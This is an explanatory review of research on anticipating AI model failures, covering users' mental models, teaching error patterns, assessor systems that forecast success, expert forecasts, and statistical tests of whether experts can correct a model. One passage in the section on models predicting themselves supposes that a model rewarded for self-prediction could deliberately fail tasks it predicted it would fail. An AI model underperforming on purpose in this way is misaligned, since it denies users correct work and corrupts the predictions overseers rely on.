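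Benchmark horizons may also overstate reliability in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with OpenAI's figures for tasks inside the company. In those figures, the length of task that models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them.

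### Do models make the mistakes people make?

People might find a model's consistent errors easier to foresee if those errors resembled their own. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with 6,261 different ones from people and 4,166 from openly available reasoning models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

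Researchers looked for the rule behind each wrong answer. They started from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, asked a language model to suggest small edits that would make the program produce the wrong answer, and kept only the edits that reproduced that answer exactly. This worked for about half of the errors, both human and machine. For example, one puzzle requires trying eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fits its surroundings. Some people had apparently flipped the pattern the same way every time.

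People and models both tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one, explained only some of the examples, or relied on the wrong feature of the grid. The models' reasoning effort predicted how much they simplified. On one set of puzzles, the programs behind people's errors were about 19% shorter than the correct programs. Programs found by the same method to reproduce correct answers were 5% shorter, so the method explains only part of the shortening.

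These results suggest that when a model fails such a puzzle, people can predict that it probably used a rule that is too simple. But about half of the errors didn't fit any small edit. The results also don't imply that people and models fail the same puzzles. ARC puzzles have short, exact rules, so errors on them may be easier to explain than errors in a legal brief or software.

### What rerunning a model can reveal

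Two models could each get 70% of 100 yes/no questions right, one by always failing the same 30 and the other by having a 70% chance of getting each question right. Nobody could tell them apart by their scores on one run. If a user ran each model five times and took the majority answer, the first would still get 70 right and the second would get about 84.

A person may not have been able to spot any directional error in a single answer from the second model, but even someone who knows nothing about the subject can find its likely mistakes by running it several times and looking for answers that the other runs contradict. The model is therefore not epistemically efficient relative to anyone who can run it again. Its developer could remove that advantage by having the model take the majority vote itself. In Hägele and colleagues' experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to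 the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change.

Disagreement between runs is good evidence that a model is unreliable on a question. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it is good evidence of a right answer only if the model's errors are mostly random. The first model gives the same answer five times on every question, including the 30 it gets wrong. The second does so on about 17 of the 100 questions, and nearly all of those answers are right.

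Rerunning also requires a task that can start again from the same point. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't reset its environment after each attempt. If the agent has mistakenly sent an email or deleted a file, a second run can show that the error was random but can't undo it.

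## Can people be taught where a model fails?

Users of an AI system form ideas about when it goes wrong, whether or not anyone teaches them. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A user's mental model is their belief about where that line runs. A user with a wrong mental model will accept some bad outputs and override some good ones.

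Bansal and colleagues built a game to find out which boundaries people can learn. Paid online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice, which earned them 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers made up the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by working out when to trust Marvin.

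In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker made most of their bad decisions in the first 45 rounds, before realising that colour didn't matter.

Workers did better when one rule described Marvin's errors ("red squares") than when it took two ("red squares and small circles"). They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. The rules were also harder to learn when Marvin's errors were partly random. Workers still improved when Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects covered by the rule and always right on objects outside it. When Marvin was also wrong on 15% of the objects outside the rule, only about half of the workers chose the best action, and workers barely improved.

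The payments may explain part of that last result. With a 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right outside the rule, so workers lost little by never trusting it. The researchers also dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam. Ordinary users would probably learn more slowly, especially as they rarely find out immediately whether an answer was right.

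Errors can also look random because users can't see what causes them. If two inputs look the same to a person but the system processes them differently, the person can't learn why it gets one right and the other wrong.

### When an update makes a team worse

*Beyond Accuracy* describes an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can hurt team performance if the new model fails where users had learned to trust the old one.

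Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right and fails the 20 that involve reading tables in scanned documents. A user who knows this does those 20 tasks correctly and accepts the model's answers on the rest, so all 100 are right. An update then raises the model's score to 90. It can now read the tables, but it fails 10 of the other 80 tasks. A user who hasn't noticed the change keeps doing the table tasks and accepting the model's other answers, so the number of correct tasks falls to 90.

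Bansal and colleagues define backward compatibility as the share of the inputs the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old model got 80 inputs right and the new one gets 70 of those right, backward compatibility is 87.5%. They suggest that developers sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for people to learn. This makes most sense for a system with one narrow job. A company updating a general chatbot has thousands of uses to consider and can't preserve every user's sense of where it fails.

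### Turning failures into lessons

Users can be told where a model fails instead of learning it by losing money. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes doing this with statements such as "our system often describes mountain climbing as skiing". Someone has to find these patterns first, and users often miss them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) followed an earlier experiment by the same team in which only half of the participants described the patterns accurately after seeing examples. That half performed significantly better.

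Mozannar and colleagues therefore automated the search. Their method needs records of how people do the task alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. A program turns each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. It then looks for groups of similar items where people would make fewer mistakes if they changed how they rely on the AI. If people already ignore the AI on some kind of image, they don't need a lesson about it.

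A language model then describes each group in words. Its first description is often too broad, so the program looks for items outside the group that fit the description and items inside it that don't, then prompts the language model to revise it. For example, one group consisted of empty highways at night. The first description didn't say the highways were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were cars in the image. When given a caption about a busy city street, the language model added that the highway was clear.

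In training, users first see a card giving the average accuracy of the AI and of people. In each lesson, they try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of the group of examples it belongs to, with advice to use or ignore the AI for that group. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, participants spotted traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered MMLU exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. Everyone saw the card, but only some participants took the lessons. Some also got live recommendations to use or ignore the AI on each item.

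| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points but did not improve it on the exam questions. The traffic-light gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). A simpler course, which used groups found by a different method and left out the descriptions, reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not a significant improvement over no lessons. But with about 50 people in each condition, 80.4% is also too close to the full lessons' 82.6% to be confident that the descriptions made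 the difference.

Some of the information on the card would also have been hard to use, because a failure pattern helps only if people can recognise it before they have the answer. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. To know which figure applied, a user would have to know how many traffic lights were in the image, which is more than the task required.

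On the exam questions, people scored 20 points lower than GPT-3.5, so knowing that it was weak on a subject didn't give them a better answer. In Bansal and colleagues' game, by contrast, the button always supplied the right answer, so any improvement in predicting the model's mistakes earned people money. Mozannar and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations were enough of a warning, since it often explained that the question couldn't be answered with the information given.

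### Are there patterns to teach?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, went through this process stage by stage to find out why it had failed on the exam questions. They began with whether the errors had any pattern worth teaching. For a group of questions $G$, let $D_w$ be all the questions the model got wrong and $D_c$ all those it got right. They calculate

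$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|D_w|}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|G \cap D_c|}.$$

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. A lesson about a group with low coverage prevents few mistakes. A very broad group, such as "complex problems", may cover most errors but also include many questions the model gets right, which lowers the error ratio. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong.

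The researchers used existing groups, which were the subjects in MMLU's mathematics and health sections and the 49 school standards that label 4,900 problems in a dataset called MathCAMPS. GPT-3.5 was weak enough to meet the threshold in every mathematics subject and in two health subjects. Those two subjects accounted for 36.7% of its errors in the health section. On MathCAMPS, five standards met the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors.

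Teachable patterns exist, but better models had fewer of them. Only one standard met the threshold for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of that model's errors. Someone who never used GPT-4o for those problems would avoid only that share of its mistakes, and would give up as many as two correct answers for each mistake avoided. The analysis used the dataset's own grouping by school standard, and other groupings might reveal patterns that the standards miss.

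### Can a program find them?

Stringham and colleagues knew which groups were worth teaching, so they could test whether automatic methods would find them. They compared four methods, including Mozannar and colleagues'. Another language model rated how closely each generated description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's.

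The method that worked best was showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the test, while Mozannar and colleagues' method never scored above 3.25. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important, so people taught from them may learn the wrong lesson. Adding the model's written reasoning to the methods' input had mixed effects. In some cases where the descriptions got worse, they shifted towards general remarks about how many steps a problem took.

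These scores measure only whether a method finds the known patterns. They don't penalise false patterns, which would be a serious fault in a training course.

### Anticipating errors and getting answers right

For the last stage, Stringham and colleagues argue that team accuracy is the wrong measure of teaching. A person can correctly judge that a model will probably fail on a question and still use its answer because they don't know the answer themselves. If a model is right on 55% of the questions in a subject and a user on 40%, teaching the user to avoid the model in that subject will improve their understanding of the model but lower their score.

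Stringham and colleagues measured understanding directly by showing 20 participants 20 MMLU questions and asking whether they would use the AI for each one, without asking for an answer. Participants then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating the model's errors. The average gain was large relative to how much the scores varied (Cohen's d of 0.88, p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points, compared with 11 for those with it.

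The results differed widely between subjects.

| Type of question | Right about the model before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Matching none of the taught patterns | 0% | 63% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons named almost all the subjects in which people improved. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions from the lessons to questions that didn't fit them. Scores also jumped on questions that matched none of the patterns, which is harder to explain. People may have worked out how to handle those questions by elimination, or something other than the patterns may have raised the scores.

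The study was small and had no control group, and people answered the same questions twice, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because the researchers trusted only two of the responses in a pilot with six online workers. A company training its staff might get results closer to the pilot's.

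Stringham and colleagues conclude that whether teaching appears to work can depend on the measure. That is plausible, but they didn't measure team accuracy. The null result on team accuracy comes from Mozannar and colleagues' study, which used different participants, so the two studies differ in more than the measure. Poor descriptions don't fully explain the null result, because Stringham and colleagues taught the same automatically generated descriptions and people still got better at anticipating errors.

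### Lessons that go out of date

Even a good lesson about where a model fails may not hold for the next version. At least four of the five MathCAMPS patterns that a GPT-3.5 user could have learned no longer met the threshold in GPT-4o. Answers to the car-wash question also changed between versions of Claude and GPT.

A developer can run a new model on an old set of questions within hours and have another model describe the errors. But Mozannar and colleagues' method also needs new records of when people rely on the new model, and users then have to unlearn what they were taught about the old one. The worker in Bansal and colleagues' game took dozens of rounds with instant feedback to learn one simple rule.

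People who have learned where older models fail are more likely to underestimate a new model than to overestimate it, and experts make the same mistake about models that don't exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

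The five-year miss was less serious than it sounds. According to a note under the post, the set had only 15 problems, so the experts expected about two correct solutions in 2026, and GPT-5.2 produced five. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The questions also change over time, so later scores could be lower.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports the panel's predictions, collected between 20 April and 11 May, of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both forecasts. An earlier paper from the institute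 found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU.

Forecasters don't always guess too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast in another survey was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 points too low. Some had ignored the existing trend and argued that the benchmark looked hard, the same habit that misleads ordinary users on single questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also says that 2025 benchmark forecasts were about right, although it may be describing the same survey.

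These were forecasts of average scores, not of failures on particular tasks. Still, anyone writing a course about a model's weaknesses should expect some of its warnings to be out of date within a year, and label each one with a model name and a date.

### What a course can give a user

A course could realistically teach users a model's average accuracy on their kind of work and a few categories where it fails unusually often. This works best when users can recognise the categories at a glance and can do those tasks themselves, or know someone who can. For example, a tax adviser who learns that a model often misapplies one country's rules on foreign pensions can do those cases by hand, while a client would need to go to an adviser.

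People can be taught where a model fails only if its failures follow a pattern. If its remaining errors are scattered thinly over many kinds of task, as most of GPT-4o's were on MathCAMPS, users can learn how often to expect a mistake but will have to check the answers to find it. Teaching them a list of the model's known types of failure could even do harm if they assume everything else is safe. Trained users also still have to test the next version, ideally on a few of their own tasks whose answers they already know, including some that the old version got right.

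## Can measurement predict failures better than intuition?

A course about a model's weak spots takes users time and goes out of date with the next version. A program can learn similar lessons from thousands of graded answers, and its owner can retrain it whenever the model changes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others, proposes a research field built on this idea. Some of them also worked on the study of 32 models and human difficulty. They call the AI system that does a task the base system. A separate "alt" system estimates whether the base system will succeed at the task. An assessor is an alt system that has learned from the base system's past results.

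The alt system has to predict whether the base system will succeed, but it doesn't have to do the task or predict exactly what the base system will do. Similarly, passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether it will get them there safely, not every turn it will take. The same is true of a speech or an illustration, which people often want from AI because they can't predict what it will produce.

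### Six cars with the same score

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026 journal version) describes six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed 62.5% of the time. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Cars C and D depend on both. Cars E and F show no simple pattern in either. Car A's owner can look at a map to decide whether to drive, but car F's owner has no similar way to predict when the car will fail.

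Zhou and his co-authors argue that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is better. This is hard to dispute, because a user who doesn't want a forecast can ignore it. They also make the stronger claim that predictability should take priority over performance, partly because human control depends on it. For example, a driver who is supposed to take over in difficult conditions can't do so reliably without knowing in advance which conditions are difficult. They add that legal liability can depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

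### Defining predictability

The 2023 paper defines how unpredictable a system is by how badly the best available predictor does. Let $i$ be a task, $s$ the AI system and $u$ the user, and let $v$ record how the result turned out (1 for success and 0 for failure in the simplest case). Then

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; E\big[\,S(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\big],$$

where $\hat p$ is a predictor's forecast and $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of predictors that someone can build within a budget $b$ of data, computing power or other resources. The average runs over the tasks, systems and users of interest. A fuller version of the definition uses the whole history of interactions and forecasts results at some later time, so that it also covers questions such as how good next year's models will be.

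A common choice for $S$ is the Brier score, $(\hat p - v)^2$. Suppose car A always arrives on the straighter roads and never on the others. A predictor that can see the road gets a perfect score of 0. For car F, if the failures have no pattern, the best forecast is 62.5% every time, which scores $0.625 \times 0.375 \approx 0.23$ on average. Some unpredictability remains at any budget. Even someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.21 when forecasting its flips.

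Like efficiency, predictability in this sense depends on the observer. Cars C and D look erratic when predictions are based only on how winding the road is, and much less erratic when they also account for the fog.

A system that always fails has an unpredictability of 0, just like one that always succeeds, so the researchers pair $\mathbb{Q}$ with the system's average success rate. They also define a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which the system's success rate and the quality of the forecasts both meet the user's minimum requirements. For car A, this would be the straighter roads. A system that is unreliable overall can be useful if people know its envelope and use the system only within it.

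A system's successes can also be hard to predict even when its behaviour is simple. For example, a program meant to sort customer complaints into five departments might send every complaint to department 4. Its output is easy to predict, but predicting when it will be right requires knowing which complaints belong in department 4, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve.

The journal version uses this example to compare several systems, but some of the numbers look wrong. It describes predictability as how accurately one can guess whether the program is correct, and gives 0.20 for a program that picks a department at random and 0.70 for one that always picks department 4. The random program is right 20% of the time, so someone who always guessed "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time. Department 4 receives 15% of complaints, so the same guess about the other program would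 be correct 85% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well someone predicts failures, because a person can score well without being able to tell successes from failures.

### Measuring questions and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the most developed attempt to build such a predictor. Its method has four steps.

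1. **Write the scales.** The researchers wrote 18 scoring guides, or rubrics, each for one kind of demand that a question can make. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Scores run from 0 to "5 or more", with example questions for each level.
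2. **Score the questions.** GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 scores. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of five people who had discussed the questions and reached a consensus.
3. **Measure the models.** Fifteen language models answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
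4. **Train an assessor.** For each model, a random forest (a program that combines the votes of many decision trees) learned to predict success from a question's 18 scores and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess.

Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that a group of $10^l$ people has a better than 95% chance of including at least one who can answer a question at level $l$. For level 3, that is a group of about a thousand.

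An ability measured this way doesn't change when the test gets harder. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding 500 copies of the 699 hardest questions would have lowered its average to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3. The model fails half of the questions at that level, though, which makes the number easy to misread.

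### A worked example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a model whose abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. The supplement has a simple formula that makes it possible to put numbers on this. It turns the gap between each ability $a$ and demand $d$ into a probability,

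$$\sigma(a-d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Gap | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The predicted chance of success depends on how the four probabilities are combined. If a task is only as doable as its hardest part, the chance is 12%, which matches the researchers' prediction of failure. But their formula uses a kind of average. The geometric mean, one of the versions they tested, gives 52%, and it would give 74% if the second ability rose to 4. So the prediction of failure assumes that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, while the formula partly allows it to. With all 18 scales and only one shortfall, the average would hide the weakness even more.

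The random forest avoids this choice by learning from the model's record how to combine the scales. It also predicted better than the best version of the formula, with an average AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers compared their assessor with two others that read the question's text directly. One was a random forest that used word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to predict success. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks missing from the training data, and finally on whole missing benchmarks. The table gives the AUC, with the calibration error in brackets. A calibration error of 0.01 means the stated probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average.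 The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Test | Assessor using the scales | Assessor using word vectors | Trained Llama model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the scales were no better than the Llama model at telling successes from failures, but they were much better calibrated. Once GPT-4o had scored the questions, training took four seconds per model instead of 300 hours. The scales had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar material. The word-vector assessor had learned patterns specific to its training benchmarks and did no better than chance on new ones.

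But the assessor using the scales also predicted less accurately on new benchmarks, especially for the strongest models. For GPT-4o, the AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, and for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that their collection has too few extremely hard questions and too little variety.

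Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the *Nature* paper, gives a more flattering figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This appears to be the AUC of 0.88, which isn't an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. Accuracy and AUC can differ widely. Someone who always predicted that o1 would succeed would be right 84% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5.

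Suppose o1 answers 100 questions and gets 16 wrong, and an assessor with an AUC of 0.71 scores how risky each answer is. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a person who checks the 20 riskiest answers will find six or seven of the errors, compared with about three if they check 20 at random. About two thirds of the 20 riskiest answers would be right, so the forecasts are better for choosing what to check than for rejecting answers outright. At an AUC of 0.85, the person would find about ten of the errors.

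Part of the forecasting power has little to do with what a question is about. An assessor given only how unusual the question was, how long it would take and how easy the answer was to guess still had an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, six of the 19 numbers worked almost as well as the full set. This makes the method look easier to use, although the best six might be different for other models.

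### Was it better than people?

The tests compared the assessor only with other programs. The researchers cite studies of human prediction but didn't ask people to forecast results on the same questions, so they have no direct evidence that the assessor beats human intuition.

In an indirect comparison, the assessor did much better without seeing the answers than Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who were barely better than chance even after reading them. But the general-scales collection runs from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and people might also find it easy to tell which end of that range a model will get wrong. A fair test would have specialists rate the same questions as the assessor, perhaps specialists like those in SciPredict, whose ratings tracked the models' success.

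The scales also rely on human judgement, since people wrote them and the levels describe how rare it is for a person to be able to answer. In the study of 32 models, people recognised hard questions but didn't become more suspicious of the answers. According to the 2023 paper, "the predictability is there, ready to be exploited". The assessor exploits it by turning a sense of difficulty into a probability based on the model's record, a step people seem to leave out.

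### Models predicting themselves

A model could also forecast its own success, and some early results were encouraging. In a 2022 study of four versions of GPT-3 on data wrangling (tidying messy data into a consistent format), the model's own confidence predicted its success better than an external assessor did. For the largest version, the Brier score was 0.096 for the model's confidence and 0.125 for the assessor. Always forecasting that version's average accuracy would have scored about 0.21.

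However, the model could report its confidence only after attempting a task, while the assessor could reject a task before anyone paid to run it. Rejecting tasks with less than a 1% estimated chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55% across all tasks to 69% among those that remained.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic also asked a model whether an answer it had given was true, and separately trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Language models had been getting better calibrated, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that the further training that made GPT-4 a chat assistant made its calibration significantly worse.

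More recent results depend on how researchers obtain the estimate. The estimates that models wrote on request were too high in Barkan and colleagues (2025) and SciPredict (2026). But in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the internal probabilities of older models separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Users of commercial chatbots usually see only written estimates, if any.

Zhou and colleagues write that external assessors beat models' self-estimates, citing a study of more than 100 tasks. The data-wrangling study, which Zhou also led, found the opposite. Which works better probably depends on the task and on how much graded data the assessor has.

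Another problem is that if developers reward a model both for doing tasks well and for predicting its own results, it can make its predictions more accurate by failing tasks it predicted it would fail. An external assessor can't do this because it has no influence over the answers.

### What it takes to use an assessor

A company that wanted to use the general-scales method would need its model to answer thousands of questions with known answers, and to do so again for each new version. The researchers offer a reduced set of 6,179 questions that gives nearly the same ability profiles, but they recommend the full set for final results. The company would also need a language model to score every incoming request on all the scales before its own model started work. For a short question, the scoring could easily cost more than the answer, but for a task that would take a model hours, it would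 add little to the cost.

So far the method covers only text, not images or robots. The collection consists of benchmark questions, most of which have a clear right answer, and few of them require a model to act and adapt over many steps. A request to improve a covering letter can be scored on all the scales, but the assessor has no record of success and failure on such work to learn from.

The assessor would miss some failures however much data it had. If two wordings of a question lead to different answers, the rubrics will typically give both wordings the same scores, so the assessor will make the same forecast for each. Li and colleagues' paired questions would probably cause the same problem, because changing a couch to a lamp reverses the right answer but hardly changes how much reasoning or knowledge the question seems to need. When a model gives different answers to the same question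 on different tries, the assessor can at best learn how often it fails and can't predict which tries will fail.

The scales also need to be extended as models improve. They stop at "5 or more", and the best models in the study already succeeded on a good share of the questions at that level. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10, along with harder questions. The newest of their 15 models date from around the end of 2024, so their results don't show how predictable the leading models of 2026 are.

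### A predictable weaker system or an erratic stronger one?

Suppose a weaker system gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and its user knows exactly which 30 it will fail and never assigns them. A stronger system gets 90 right, but nobody can tell which 10 it will get wrong. If each correct result adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts $c$ points, the weaker system scores 70 and the stronger one scores $90 - 10c$.

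| Cost of a wrong result | Weaker, predictable | Stronger, erratic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | −10 |

Predictability should therefore come before performance only when mistakes can do serious harm. Someone choosing drug doses should probably use the weaker but more predictable system, while someone brainstorming titles for a talk should use the stronger one.

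Which system is better can depend on how long it takes to check results. If the user needs all 100 tasks done correctly, they can use the weaker system and do the 30 leftover tasks by hand, or use the stronger but erratic system and check all 100 results. If checking a result takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the checks take as long as 25 tasks, and redoing the 10 wrong ones brings the total to 35, slightly more than the 30 for the weaker system. If checking takes a tenth as long, the total is 20, and the stronger system is better.

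The example also assumes that the weaker system's failures can be predicted perfectly, which no assessor in these studies comes close to doing. With an imperfect assessor, the user misses some failures and turns away some tasks the system could have done. Predictability would then have to be worth even more to make up for 20 points of accuracy.

The 2023 paper gives a real example of the trade-off between accuracy and predictability, from a competition in which AI agents looked for rewards in a simulated environment. An agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the researchers say that plotting the two qualities could lead someone to prefer Juohmaru. Whether that preference is right depends on how much harm a failure does, and failing to find a reward in a simulation does no harm.

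Instead of choosing between two systems, users can often put an assessor in front of the stronger one and set the minimum predicted chance of success as high as the work requires, as in the data-wrangling study. This rules out some tasks the system would have done correctly, but it makes the remaining results more reliable, to a degree that depends on the assessor.

Developers could also make models easier to predict. One proposal in the study of 32 models is to penalise mistakes on easy questions more heavily during training than those on hard ones. This could cause some loss of performance on the hardest tasks, but users would have a range of easy tasks they could delegate without first having to predict whether the model would fail.

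## How can one test whether an AI leaves human experts nothing to correct?

Nobody can prove that a system is epistemically efficient, because that would mean checking every prediction anyone could make about its errors. But epistemic efficiency requires the system's errors to average zero over any group of questions an expert picks beforehand, so people can test it one group at a time. If the average clearly differs from zero for one group, the system is not efficient.

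Suppose an AI system gives a 70% probability to each of 200 events. An expert looks at the list and writes down beforehand that 70% is too high. Later 116 of the events happen, which is 58%. The gap is 12 points. With 200 independent events, the observed rate typically strays from the true one by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points, so the gap is about 3.4 standard errors. Luck would produce such a gap, in the direction the expert named, less than once in a thousand tries.

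If a share $f$ of the events happens and the forecast is $p$, the mean squared error is $f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2$. When 58% of the events happen, the error is 0.258 for a forecast of 70% and 0.244 for a forecast of 58%. This improvement overstates the expert's contribution, because the expert said only that 70% was too high and couldn't have known the right figure was 58%. If they had suggested 65%, the error would have been 0.249. A fair test of any particular correction needs new events.

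Smaller biases take far more data to detect. To expect a gap of $z$ standard errors from a bias of size $\delta$, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

events. For forecasts of 70%, that gives the following numbers.

| Size of the bias | Events for an expected gap of two standard errors | Events for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 points | 60 | 115 |
| 5 points | 340 | 660 |
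| 3 points | 930 | 1,800 |
| 1 point | 8,400 | 16,500 |

The two columns differ because luck makes the observed gap smaller than the expected gap half the time. If a system has a real bias of 3 points, a tester with 930 events therefore has only an even chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors. For an 80% chance, the expected gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Correcting a 3-point bias would lower the mean squared error by only 0.0009, so a system can have many small predictable biases that nobody has enough data to find.

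All of this assumes the events are independent. If the 200 events were 20 elections with ten related questions each, and outcomes within an election had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would nearly double. The 12-point gap would then be only 1.8 standard errors.

### Checking the system against its own record

Real forecasts are rarely all 70%. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a test that works for forecasts of any size. The tester collects past estimates $a$ and true values $x$ and fits the line

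$$x = \alpha + \beta a + v,$$

where $v$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. If the estimates have no predictable error of this kind, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1. The test is whether both hold at once, allowing for sampling error. When they don't, the fitted line is itself a correction.

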